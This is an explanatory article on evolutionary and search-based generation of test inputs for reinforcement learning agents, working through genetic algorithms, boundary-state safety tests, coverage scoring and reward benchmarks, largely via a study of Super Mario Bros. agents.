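# Evolutionary generation of diverse test inputs for reinforcement learning agents

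## Learned policies, test cases and genetic algorithms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent observes. Researchers have trained policies to drive simulated cars, balance simulated bodies and play video games. To find where a policy fails, some software testers use evolutionary search, in which they generate many test situations, keep the promising ones, vary them, and repeat.

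A simulated humanoid shows why it can be worth searching for test inputs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained it to stand without falling. Each episode, meaning one run from a starting state to an end state, began from a random standing pose. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell only from a few rare starting poses, about once in 110,000 episodes.

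### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as five parts, (S, s₀, A, P, R). In a toy game played on a strip of cells numbered 0 to 12, with pits at cells 3 and 7, the cells are the states S, and cell 0 is the initial state s₀. The actions A are R (step one cell right), J (jump two cells right, over the cell between) and W (wait). P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a jump from cell 2 falls short one time in ten, P(2, J, 4) = 0.9 and P(2, J, 3) = 0.1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step, such as one point per cell gained.

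An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. Tappler and colleagues divide terminal states into goal states, where the agent has accomplished its task (cell 12), and unsafe states, which it should never enter (the pits).

A deterministic policy π assigns one action to every state. Running it until the episode ends produces a trace s₀, a₁, r₁, s₁, a₂, r₂, s₂, and so on. The accumulated reward is the sum of the rewards in the trace. Agents are usually trained to maximize the return, a sum in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as much as a reward of about 0.35 now.

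### Why ordinary runs miss failures

The humanoid's falls barely affect its average score over ordinary runs. If a full episode scored 1,000 points and a fall scored none, one fall in 110,000 episodes would lower the average by less than a hundredth of a point.

Counting failures instead of averaging rewards helps only if the tester can run enough episodes. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. For the humanoid, that chance drops below 5% only after about 330,000 runs, more episodes than the agent's whole training took. Uesato and colleagues give the general rule that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. They imagine a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. That company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles before it could reasonably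 release the car. On the humanoid, a search guided by a surrogate (a learned model that takes little compute to predict a test's outcome) needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall.

More recent test subjects are often much easier to break. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran agents from 1,000 random starts each and chose relatively robust ones to compare testing methods on. Even these failed on 1.1% of starts in MountainCar (an underpowered car rocking its way out of a valley), 1.6% in BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 7.2% in CARLA (a city-driving simulator). At these rates, a thousand random runs find ten or more failures, which makes random testing a strong baseline. Kang and colleagues found that it beat many purpose-built methods on simple tasks, though papers proposing new methods often leave it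 out of their comparisons. Guided search mattered more in the complex environments. The case for evolutionary search is therefore strongest where failures are rare, where runs take a lot of time or computing power, or where the tester wants many kinds of failure.

Testing an agent from every possible start is infeasible. A start in BipedalWalker consists of 15 continuous numbers. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10^15 starts, and running them all at one second each would take about 30 million years. Starts in CARLA have 66 numbers, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DreamTest* that a single simulator run can last tens of seconds. Outcomes also vary by chance, so an agent that passes once from a given start may fail from the same start the next time.

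### What a tester can vary

A tester can change the actions that come before the policy takes control. In *Super Mario Bros.*, replaying "right, right, jump" might leave Mario on a ledge just before a gap, where the policy takes over. The replayed list is an action trace, and the policy does not choose any of its actions. Tappler and colleagues evolve such lists, which they call fuzz traces, to bring the agent into a wide variety of states. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used simpler methods in an earlier paper, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let an agent play for a while and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions. They also started it from positions in the middle of games that humans or other agents had played.

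A tester can also edit the states inside a recorded episode. For example, if a recording of a highway drive has a car in the middle of its lane at the fourth second, with the action "go straight", the tester can move the car half a metre towards the edge and continue from there. This makes it possible to test states deep in an episode without replaying everything before them, but the edit may produce a state that no drive could reach, or leave later actions in the recording that the policy would never choose. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that every state in an episode be reachable from the initial state, and that the policy, started from that same initial state, choose the actions the episode contains.

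Recent work most often uses the starting configuration as the test input, meaning the settings that define how an episode begins. For a parking agent, these are the goal slot, the car's position and heading, and which other slots are occupied. Putting a parked car in the slot beside the goal makes a new test. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. As a result, a tester who wants to see the policy in an awkward position halfway through an episode must find a start from which the policy reaches that position on its own.

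### A genetic algorithm on six actions

A genetic algorithm can search any of these spaces, provided it can score, cut up and alter the candidates. A sequence of actions is about the simplest candidate that meets these requirements. The strip of cells can again serve as an example, with jumps that never fail and sequences of six actions as the candidates.

The algorithm begins with a population of candidates, in this example four random sequences. It runs each one and computes its fitness, the score used to choose which candidates to keep and vary. Fitness here is the number of the last cell reached, or 0 after a fall into a pit.

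| Candidate | Actions | Cells reached | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R R J J W W | 1, 2, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| B | W W J J J J | 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 |
| C | R R R J J J | 1, 2, 3 (pit) | 0 |
| D | J J W W W R | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 5 |

Selection picks the parents. One common scheme gives each candidate a chance of being picked in proportion to its fitness. The scores add up to 19, so B has 8 chances in 19, A has 6, D has 5 and C has none. Zolfagharian and colleagues instead use tournaments, which draw a handful of candidates at random and favour the fitter ones. Suppose the draw yields A and B.

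Crossover cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the tails. A cut after the third action divides A into R R J and J W W, and B into W W J and J J J. The offspring are:

- R R J J J J, which visits cells 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and scores 10
- W W J J W W, which stops at cell 4 and scores 4

The better child combines A's fast start with B's strong finish and outscores both parents. Mutation then makes a small random change. For example, replacing the fifth action of R R J J J J with a step gives R R J J R J, which leads into the pit at cell 7 and scores 0. Mutation can also insert, remove or append actions, so sequences can grow or shrink.

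Finally, the algorithm selects the next population. If it keeps the four best candidates from the parents and offspring combined, these are R R J J J J (10), B (8), A (6) and D (5). The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, the scores stop improving, or some candidate is good enough.

Two of the four survivors now end in the same four jumps. The algorithm makes progress through this narrowing, but testers may want variety, so test generators often add a term to the score for coverage, a measure of how much of the possible states or behaviours the tests have exercised. The score also depends on what the search is for. Distance travelled suits a search for sequences that get far into the game, while a search for failures needs a score that favours candidates that come close to failing. Reward is often used to estimate closeness to failure, but it can be a poor measure. In Cart Pole, where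 the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lin and colleagues note that every successful test earns the same reward, so the reward can't be used to distinguish a near miss from an easy pass.

No policy chose the mutant's six actions, so its fall doesn't show how any policy behaves. To turn the mutant into a test, the tester replays only the first four actions, R R J J, which leave the agent on cell 6 at the edge of the pit, and then lets the policy choose every action after that.

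### Valid, failed, different

A count of failures is hard to interpret until the tester has determined whether each test was valid, whether the policy actually failed it, and whether the failure differs from those already found.

A test is valid if it can occur in the environment and the policy under test makes its own decisions in it. Witty and colleagues broke the first condition in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by tracing the line segments of a grid. They put a trained agent at its normal starting point with one segment already filled in, which could never happen in ordinary play. The agent's reward fell about tenfold, although the board was, if anything, closer to completion than usual. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later found large drops in performance across many simplified Atari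 games. In Pong, for instance, agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and they did worse when the opponent stood still. Such experiments help explain what a policy has learned, but they do not show that it would fail in the game as it is normally played.

A test that is valid in this sense may still be impossible to pass. Once Mario has run off a ledge into a wide gap, for example, the state is reachable but every action ends badly. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) call a test solvable if some sequence of actions passes it, and they keep only tests that at least one policy has passed. An unsolvable test gives no information about the policy's quality. Kang and colleagues use "valid" for much the same property, so the term's meaning varies between papers. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) reviewed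 18 papers in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* and found that most methods that mutate tests or alter the simulation use arbitrary rules to judge whether the result is realistic.

The test oracle is the rule that classifies a trace as a pass or a fail. Betten and colleagues write a test case as x = (s₀, key), where the key fixes all the simulator's random draws. Running policy π on x gives a trace exec(x, π), and the oracle is O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), where the testing criterion TC returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. For a humanoid, the criterion might be whether the body falls within 300 steps. Someone has to choose this limit, and a run in which the body falls at step 301 counts as a pass.

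Oracles also differ in whether they detect safety failures or reward failures. A safety failure occurs when the agent enters an unsafe state, regardless of its reward. A reward failure occurs when the accumulated reward stays below a chosen threshold. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a driverless car whose reward depends on arriving early. Ignoring stop signs is a safety failure, but it increases the reward because the car arrives sooner. They also describe a highway car that receives a positive reward at each step above 60 miles per hour and a negative one below. If it drives at 25 miles per hour the whole way, it has a reward failure even though it hits nothing.

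Agents that earn more reward tend to fail fewer safety tests, though not reliably. Tappler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.7 between failure frequency and reward across Mario agents at several stages of training, but among the lightly trained agents, the safest one earned the least. Some oracles combine safety and performance in a single verdict. Kang and colleagues, for example, record a "crash" in CARLA both when the car collides and when it fails to arrive within 200 steps, so their CARLA crash counts can include runs without a collision.

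It is hard to decide whether two failures are different, because the answer depends on what the tester compares. A search that starts from known failures may return one of them unchanged. It may also shift a car's starting position by a centimetre and produce the same collision, which is a new failure if the tester compares configurations but not if the tester compares behaviour. Xu and colleagues check both, because different failure behaviours may expose different defects. The choice of criterion also affects which method looks best. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz, which mutates starting states, was the strongest at finding crashes, while SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones, found a wider range of crash behaviour.

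## Evolving action sequences to test a Super Mario Bros. agent

In 2022, Tappler and colleagues tested agents that had learned to play the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, in which Mario runs from left to right past pits and enemies. Their method begins with a search program that finishes the level once, without any learning. The record of that run is called the reference trace, and dangerous positions found during the search become safety tests. A genetic algorithm then turns the reference trace into many other action sequences, called fuzz traces.

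The agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of each available action. They took four consecutive screen images as input, because a single image doesn't show whether Mario is rising or falling. The agents earned up to 5 points per step for moving right and lost points for time spent and 25 points for dying. They differed in the moves they could make. The "2-moves" agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The "basic" agent could also run slowly to the right or left. The "right-complex" agent could not run left, but it could press up and down, which gave it the largest set of actions.

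### Finding a way through the level

The search is depth-first. From each state, it takes the first available action and continues from the resulting state. When Mario dies, the program returns to the most recent state that still has an untried action and takes that one. It stops the first time Mario reaches the goal. The actions that led there, without the abandoned branches, form the reference trace.

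This search used only the simplest agent's two moves, which are enough to finish most levels. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) later ran the same search on the game's first four levels. It took between 8 seconds and two and a half minutes.

The strip with pits at cells 3 and 7 is small enough to search by hand. Suppose the program always tries a step (R) before a jump (J). It steps to cells 1 and 2 and then into the pit at 3. It returns to cell 2, jumps to 4, steps to 5 and 6, and falls into the pit at 7. It then returns to cell 6, jumps to 8, and takes four more steps to the goal at cell 12. The reference trace is R R J R R J R R R R.

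The boundary states the program records are cells 2 and 6, where it had to come back and try something else. Tappler and colleagues define a boundary state as one that is not "bad" but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state. A state is bad if every possible policy starting there ends in an unsafe state with probability 1.

The search finds only some of the states that fit this definition. Cell 1 is also a boundary state, since a jump from there lands in the pit at 3, but the program never tried that jump. If it tries J before R, it jumps from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 without falling and records no boundary states. The safety tests therefore depend partly on the order in which the program tries the actions.

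### How often to repeat an action

If a jump sometimes falls short, trying it once will not reveal everything that can happen. The program therefore repeats each action several times in each state. The number of repetitions is

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p),

where p is the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur, and c is the confidence the tester wants. The formula follows from the chance of missing an outcome of probability p in n tries, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − c and solving for n gives the number of repetitions. For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1 the result is 21.9, so the program repeats each action 22 times. For p = 0.01 it would need 230.

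Tappler and colleagues present the 22 repetitions as giving 90% confidence that the search has visited any reachable state. That is correct for one rare outcome of one action, but not for all such outcomes together. If there are 100 independent outcomes, each with probability 0.1, the chance of seeing all of them with 22 repetitions is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A 90% chance of seeing all 100 requires about a 99.9% chance of seeing each, which takes 66 repetitions. Tripling the work is often feasible, but to choose the number properly, a tester has to know how many rare outcomes there are and how rare they get. Nobody may know either if the game's inner workings are hidden.

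Missed outcomes can cause the program to overlook a boundary state, because a risky jump never failed in its runs, or to record a survivable position as hopeless, because the one lucky bounce that saves Mario never occurred.

### Testing at boundary states

To run a safety test, the tester replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then hands control to the policy. For cell 6 on the strip, that means replaying R R J R R. In the Mario experiment, the policy then played for up to 40 steps, and the test failed if Mario died within them and passed otherwise. Each test ran ten times because both the game and the agent can behave randomly. The reference trace continues from each boundary state to the goal, so the goal can be reached from all of them.

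Tappler and colleagues call this the simple suite and add two larger ones. The interval suite also hands over control a few steps before or after each boundary state. The action-coverage suite starts k steps before each boundary state, plays every possible sequence of k actions, and hands over control after each sequence. With five available actions, this gives 25 tests per boundary state for k = 2 and 125 for k = 3. On the game's second level, the k = 2 suite for the right-complex agent didn't finish in time for the paper.

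The extra actions in the action-coverage suite can also make a test unsolvable, for example if Mario is already falling into a pit when the policy takes control. The method discards tests in which the replayed actions consistently end the episode, but here Mario is still alive when the replay stops, so it keeps the test and counts it as a policy failure.

After 80,000 training episodes, the right-complex agent failed about 38% of its runs on the simple suite, and the 2-moves agent failed 10%. Every agent died at least once in every suite. The right-complex agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training. At the third and fourth boundary states, the interval suite exposed failures that the simple suite had missed, so shifting the handover by a few steps can change whether the agent fails. Agents trained on the second level did considerably worse,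 and even the 2-moves agent failed nearly every run at several of its boundary states.

The 38% is an average over positions chosen because they are dangerous, so it is not the agent's chance of dying in an ordinary game. A smaller set of moves is plausibly easier to learn, but part of the gap between the two agents may be luck in training, since Tappler and colleagues report no repeated training runs for them. Running each test ten times also leaves some noise. For an agent trained with rarer rewards, the simple suite produced failures at boundary state 11, while the interval suite, which contains the same test, produced none. This is unsurprising, since a test with a 10% chance of failing will pass ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

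The suite misses some dangerous places. In 2024 Tappler and colleagues retrained agents for the third level on examples of safe play near the positions where they had failed. The retrained agents passed almost all of the boundary tests but still earned little reward, because they kept failing at a point that no test covered. The group had to add examples from around that point and retrain the agents again. By then the group had also changed the tests to replace 1% of the policy's actions at random, so that a run sometimes strays into dangerous states beside the reference trace.

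### When a dead end is not dead

The search keeps a list of the states it has visited and never enters one twice. This saves time and prevents loops, but it can produce wrong labels wherever an agent can undo its moves.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with an alcove to the east and the exit to the north. The search goes east first. The only move from the alcove is west to the junction, which is already on the list, so the search skips it. It then records the alcove as a failed branch, returns to the junction and goes north to the exit. The junction now counts as a boundary state, although nothing in the building is dangerous and the robot could have walked out of the alcove at any time.

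Automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions that reach a goal, has the same problem. Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016), in *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search*, describe a truck that loads a package and can unload it again. Even after the search has tried everything else from the loaded state, it cannot label that state a dead end, because a solution might begin by unloading. Their program labels a state dead only after it has expanded every state reachable from it without finding the goal. Stanford and Veanes (2023), in *Incremental Dead State Detection in Logarithmic Time*, use a separate label, "unknown", for a state whose outgoing moves have all been recorded but which can still lead to states whose moves have not. The alcove is "unknown" in this sense when the search backs out of it, since the junction still has an untried exit.

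The difficulty disappears when no state can recur because, as Steinmetz and Hoffmann point out, a depth-first search that backs out of a state has then explored everything that could follow from it. Tappler and colleagues note that Mario comes close to this condition when he can only move right. Most of the boundary labels in the 2022 experiment are therefore probably correct. But Tappler and colleagues also suggest leaving the game clock out of the state, so that the search can merge similar states and finish sooner. Without the clock, Mario can jump against a pipe, slide back down and return to exactly the state he started from. The search would then record the positions along that jump as failed, even if a better-timed jump from the same spot clears the pipe.

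The 2024 experiments included gridworlds, which are mazes of square cells where an agent can turn round and walk back. The risk of false labels is greater there. In that paper, Tappler and colleagues describe a boundary state as a branching point from which the search first explored only failing runs, but in a maze a branch can look like a failure merely because it leads back to a cell already on the list.

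A false boundary state still makes a usable test, but usually an easy one, which lowers the agent's measured failure rate. If an agent fails half its runs at ten real boundary states and none at ten false ones, its reported failure rate is 25% instead of 50%. One fix would be to record the moves that the search skips. Once the search has reached the goal, the program can work backwards from the reference trace and remove the dead-end label from every state that has a recorded path back to it. The tester could also run several other policies from each supposed dead end, much as Betten and colleagues do to confirm that a test is solvable.

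Even a correct label applies only to the moves that the search used. Mario may be unable to avoid a fall by running and jumping to the right, but the basic agent, which can also steer left, might still avoid it.

### Breeding the fuzz traces

The boundary tests stay close to a single route through the level, so Tappler and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to reach other situations. Its first population contains only the actions of the reference trace. In each of 50 generations, the algorithm creates 50 offspring, runs them in the game and scores them, for a total of 2,500 runs. It selects parents with probability proportional to their fitness. With probability 0.25 it crosses two parents, and otherwise it mutates one.

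Crossover cuts both parents at the same random step, as in the earlier example, but produces only one child, which joins the first parent's start to the second parent's tail. Mario may be in quite different places at that step in the two runs. If the tail begins with a jump that took him over a pit in the second parent, he may jump well short of the pit in the child.

To mutate a trace, the algorithm draws a length x between 1 and 15 and randomly inserts, removes or changes x actions at a random point, or appends x actions at the end. After each operation it stops with probability 0.2, and otherwise draws a new length and operation. A mutation therefore averages five operations of eight actions each, or around 40 actions in total, which is a large change in a level where 280 actions bring Mario close to the end.

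Changing a single action can make a trace fail. On the strip, the reference trace begins R R J. Removing the first step leaves R J, and the jump from cell 1 lands in the pit at cell 3. Inserting an extra step at the start makes the trace begin R R R, which ends in the same pit, as does changing the first step to a jump. Appending actions has no effect, because the run has already ended at the goal. Many offspring will fail in this way, so the algorithm relies on its fitness score to select the few that survive and go somewhere new.

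The offspring replace the whole previous population, whereas in the earlier strip example a good parent stayed and competed with its children. The algorithm stores the fittest trace of each generation and returns these as the fuzz traces at the end. Taking one trace per generation spreads the selection over the whole search, while the 50 highest scorers overall might include many near-copies from one successful family.

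The algorithm never runs the policy under test, so one set of fuzz traces can be used to test every agent with the same moves. Generating the traces takes a few hours on a laptop, compared with several days on a computing cluster to train the agents. Because the algorithm doesn't run the policy, it also cannot target a particular policy's weaknesses. A tester finds these only by replaying part of a fuzz trace, letting the policy take over and comparing the policy's reward with that of the fuzz trace.

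### Scoring the offspring

The fitness of an action trace τ is a weighted sum of three terms:

F(τ) = 2 · fc(τ) + 1.5 · r_pos(τ) + 1 · (1 − |r_neg(τ)|)

The coverage term fc is the number of states the trace visits that no earlier generation had visited. The positive reward r_pos mostly measures how far Mario gets. The negative reward r_neg is for time and deaths, and the formula subtracts its size from 1 so that a smaller penalty gives a higher score. The algorithm divides each quantity by its largest value in the current generation, so all three lie between 0 and 1.

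Two hypothetical offspring illustrate the trade-off between the terms. Offspring A has coverage 0.75, positive reward 0.9 and negative reward 0.5. Offspring B has coverage 1.0, positive reward 0.4 and negative reward 0.8. B might be a run that explores an unusual route, loses time and dies halfway.

| Offspring | Coverage part | Positive-reward part | Negative-reward part | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
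| A | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 3.35 |
| B | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 2.8 |

A scores higher than B, although B visited more new states than any other trace in its generation. Tappler and colleagues chose the weights to favour exploration, but the two reward terms can add up to 2.5 points together, while coverage can add at most 2. B would score higher than A only if the coverage weight rose above 4.2. The algorithm can't store B as the trace for this generation, but B may still pass on its actions. If A and B were the only candidates, B would have a 46% chance of selection in each draw.

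Because the algorithm rescales the terms in every generation, equal scores can represent very different results. The best explorer in the first generation may find 400 new states and the best in the fortieth only five, but both get a coverage score of 1.0. The algorithm therefore continues to reward exploration when new states become scarce, even if a trace adds very few.

The coverage formula in the 2022 paper doesn't match its description. Write Cov_prev for the set of states that earlier generations visited and Cov(τ) for the states that τ visits. The printed formula is

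fc(τ) = |Cov_prev ∖ Cov(τ)| / max |Cov_prev ∖ Cov(τ′)|,

where the maximum is over all traces τ′ in the current generation. The expression X ∖ Y means the members of X that are not in Y, so the formula counts old states that the trace failed to visit. The text describes a count of "newly visited states", which would be Cov(τ) ∖ Cov_prev.

On the strip, the direction of the set difference can change which trace scores higher. Suppose earlier generations have visited cells 0 to 6 and the current generation has two traces. The first, R R R, visits cells 0, 1 and 2 and falls into the pit at 3. It discovers no new cells and misses the old cells 4, 5 and 6, so the printed formula gives it 3/3, a perfect score. The second, R R J R R J R R, crosses both pits and discovers cells 8, 9 and 10. It misses only one old cell, the pit at 3, and scores 1/3. If the set difference is reversed, the first trace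 scores 0 and the second scores 1.

The printed formula is probably a mistake. It would favour traces in which Mario dies early, which contradicts the stated aim of the search, and in 2024 Tappler and colleagues again described the term as the number of new states that a run explores. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone would build a search that avoids new states.

### What a count of states misses

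Even with the corrected formula, the coverage score depends on which situations count as the same state. Suppose Mario waits for a second at the start and then follows an old route exactly. If the state includes the clock, every state along the way is new because he reaches each position a second later, but without the clock the run adds no new states. At the finest level of detail, almost every state is new, and the coverage term measures little more than how long a run lasts. If the states are very coarse, a fast approach to a pit may count as the same state as a slow one, although only the slow approach leaves room to stop.

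In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the number of bins affects state coverage. They divided each dimension of the state into 5, 10 or 100 intervals, called bins, and counted two situations as the same state if they fell into the same bin on every dimension. In the driving simulator CARLA, the tests generated by their tool CureFuzz covered 8% of the states with 5 bins per dimension, 3.4% with 10 and about 0.01% with 100.

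The number of bins can also change how test methods rank. With 5 bins, MDPFuzz covered more than a method based on a generative model (7.3% against 5.0%). It covered less with 10 bins (1.3% against 1.6%) and slightly more with 100, but the margins of error overlap in these two comparisons, so they may be ties. A tester who used only 5 bins would have reported a clear advantage for MDPFuzz that the results with 10 and 100 bins don't confirm.

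However the tester merges states, the coverage term has a second weakness, because it rewards new states even when they all pose the same problem. On a long flat stretch, Mario can be at hundreds of positions and heights where the right move is to keep running. A fuzz trace in which Mario hops along this stretch collects many new states but gives the policy no new decision to make. The coverage term still scores it far higher than a trace that adds a single new state, at the edge of a pit and at an unusual speed, even though that state might expose a fault.

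Studies of other test methods also suggest that covering more states does not necessarily mean finding more failures. In Coop Navi, a simulation in which three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, He and colleagues found that CureFuzz covered nearly three times as many states as the generative method when they used 5 bins. But the generative method found 185 collisions on average, compared with 85 for CureFuzz. The generative method concentrated on positions near the edge of the permitted area, where collisions were evidently easy to produce, while CureFuzz's collisions were more spread out.

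Kang and colleagues report a more extreme result for SeqDivFuzz, which guides its search mainly by state coverage. In 12 hours on the two-legged robot, it found 97 crashes, while random testing found 8,026. Most of the gap comes from speed, since SeqDivFuzz completed only 7,413 tests in that time and random testing completed 444,764. SeqDivFuzz's tests were also less likely to end in a crash, at 1.3% compared with 1.8% for random tests.

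## Comparing the agent's reward with the reward of the evolved sequences

An agent's score is hard to judge without knowing what score was possible. An agent that earns 580 points in a Mario level may have played almost perfectly or missed half of the available points, and for most games nobody can calculate the best achievable average. In their 2022 experiment, Tappler and colleagues therefore used the fuzz traces as a benchmark. The genetic algorithm selects traces partly for high reward, so their average reward is one that at least one way of playing has achieved. The traces also bring the agent into situations that it might never reach on its own.

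### The two comparisons

In the simpler comparison, the tester replays every fuzz trace ten times from the start of the level, adds up the rewards in each run and averages the sums. The policy then plays ten episodes from the same start, and the tester averages its rewards too. With one fuzz trace from each of 50 generations, there are 500 replays but only ten episodes of the policy, so the policy's average is much less certain than the traces' average.

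The start of the level is also the one situation that the agent met in every training episode. To test it in less familiar places, Tappler and colleagues use a procedure they call robust performance testing. It begins with prefixes (opening parts of fuzz traces) that are 20 actions long:

1. Pick a fuzz trace at random, play its first 20 actions and record the reward they earn.
2. From the state this leads to, play the rest of the fuzz trace ten times and average the reward.
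3. From the same state, let the policy play to the end of the episode ten times and average the reward.
4. Add the reward from the prefix to both averages.

The tester does this for ten randomly picked traces and averages the results, which gives one value for the traces and one for the policy. The tester then repeats the procedure with prefixes of 40 actions, 60 actions and so on, until fewer than ten traces are long enough. The values form two curves when plotted against prefix length. Each pair of points takes 200 continuations from the states that the ten prefixes reached, so the simulator must be able to save and restore states.

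Suppose a prefix earns 200 points, the rest of the trace earns 500 on average, and the policy earns 380 from the state where the prefix ends. Including the prefix, the totals are 700 for the trace and 580 for the policy. The gap is 120 points whether or not the tester counts the prefix, because both totals include the same 200. However, counting the prefix raises the policy's reward from 76% to 83% of the trace's reward.

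A longer prefix makes the policy look better when total rewards are compared. If the prefix earns 600 points, and the trace then earns 100 while the policy again earns 76% of that, the totals are 700 and 676. The ratio is 0.97, although the policy is no better than before. A tester who wants a ratio should therefore calculate it from the continuations alone.

### Why the curves converge

The gap in points also tends to shrink as the prefixes get longer, because less reward remains. When the prefix is the whole trace, the gap is zero for any policy. The strip with pits at cells 3 and 7 shows how this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a policy always steps right and never jumps, and each cell gained is worth one point. The reference trace R R J R R J R R R R earns 12.

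| Prefix replayed | Handover at | The policy then | Policy's total | Gap to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | cell 0 | falls into the pit at 3 | 3 | 9 |
| R R J | cell 4 | falls into the pit at 7 | 7 | 5 |
| R R J R R J | cell 8 | walks to the goal | 12 | 0 |

The policy is equally incapable in all three rows, but by the third, the prefix includes every jump. The left end of the curves is therefore the harder test, and a small gap at the right end is weak evidence of skill. Drops in the gap can still be useful. Here, the gap drops each time the prefix grows to include a jump, which locates the two obstacles that the policy can't handle. In the Mario experiment, each point averages over ten traces that may have reached different parts of the level after the same number of actions, so these drops will blur together. Plotting each trace separately would keep them visible.

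The gap can also widen for a while. If a fuzz trace takes Mario onto a high ledge that the policy never visits in its own games, the policy may do worse from there than from the start. That would be a sign of poor robustness, which the simple comparison can't reveal.

The traces' own curve carries almost no information. Cutting a trace at action 20 or at action 200 doesn't change what the whole trace earns on average, so the curve should be flat. If it rises or falls, the traces sampled at that length happened to be better or worse, or the prefixes are so long that only the longer traces can provide them. The policy's curve moves for the same reasons, so a tester should look at the gap between the curves rather than at either one alone.

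### What the Mario agents earned

On the first level, only the 2-moves agent trained for 80,000 episodes beat the fuzz traces at short prefix lengths. After 20,000 episodes, none of the three agents came close, and the basic agent improved little over the next 60,000. Tappler and colleagues suggest that a larger set of moves may make an agent less robust. They attribute the basic agent's poor results to its ability to run left, which increases the number of situations it can get into.

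However, they evolved separate fuzz traces for each set of moves, so the three agents faced different benchmarks. If the genetic algorithm finds worse traces when it has more moves, the agents with more moves face easier benchmarks. A fairer comparison would replay the 2-moves traces for all three agents, which is possible because the larger sets include those two moves.

On the second level, no agent reached the benchmark until very late, when the prefixes had already taken Mario past several dangerous places. The basic agent did about as well as the others there, so running left was not an obvious handicap. More training didn't help. The 2-moves agent did better after 40,000 episodes than after 80,000, though with a single training run this may be chance.

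Tappler and colleagues also trained agents with sparse rewards, which come less often. These agents earned 10 points for completing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy, and still lost 25 for dying. In all but one comparison, they failed more safety tests than agents trained with the ordinary rewards for the same 20,000 episodes. This was unexpected, because the penalty for dying was larger relative to what they could earn and should have made them more careful. In the reward comparison, none earned nearly as much as the fuzz traces until the prefixes were longer than 280 actions.

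The tests scored these agents with the ordinary rewards, on the assumption that an agent that has learned to finish the level should do well under either scheme. This is mostly fair, but the two schemes can reward the same behavior differently. For example, a detour to fetch a power-up earns 10 points under the sparse scheme but only loses time under the ordinary one.

The correlation of −0.7 between reward and failure frequency, mentioned earlier, comes from the safety tests. Squaring it gives 0.49, so differences in reward account for about half of the variation in failure frequency. Part of this correlation follows from how reward is calculated. A safety test lasts up to 40 steps and each step earns at most 5 points, so if Mario dies after ten steps, the agent loses 25 points and the chance to earn up to 150 more. An agent that dies often will therefore have a low reward in those tests,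 whatever it earns elsewhere. Testing whether reward predicts safety would require comparing reward from ordinary episodes with failures in the safety tests.

### What a gap can mean

An agent can beat the fuzz traces and still play badly, because a fuzz trace is a fixed list of actions and can't adjust to random events. Suppose that on the strip a step fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it was, while jumps always work. The reference trace takes two steps before each jump. If any of these four steps fails, the next jump starts one cell too early and ends in a pit. The trace therefore gets past both pits with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%. A policy that checks its position before jumping would get past them every time, but a policy that dies in 30% of its games would also beat the trace.

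The reward of the fuzz traces is not an upper bound on the agent's reward, even in a game without chance. The genetic algorithm stops after 50 generations, and its fitness score also increases when a run visits new states, so it can select a slow, exploratory run over a fast one. If the fuzz traces earn half of the possible reward, an agent that matches them also earns only half.

An agent that earns less reward than the fuzz traces has not necessarily made a mistake either. The genetic algorithm restarted the game 2,500 times and kept what worked. A surviving trace may jump over an enemy that isn't yet on the screen because other candidates ran into it. A policy that sees only the last four images might be unable to anticipate that enemy. This explanation is weak for Mario, where the agents practised the same level for tens of thousands of episodes and could have learned where enemies appear,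 but it is stronger for games where the layout changes.

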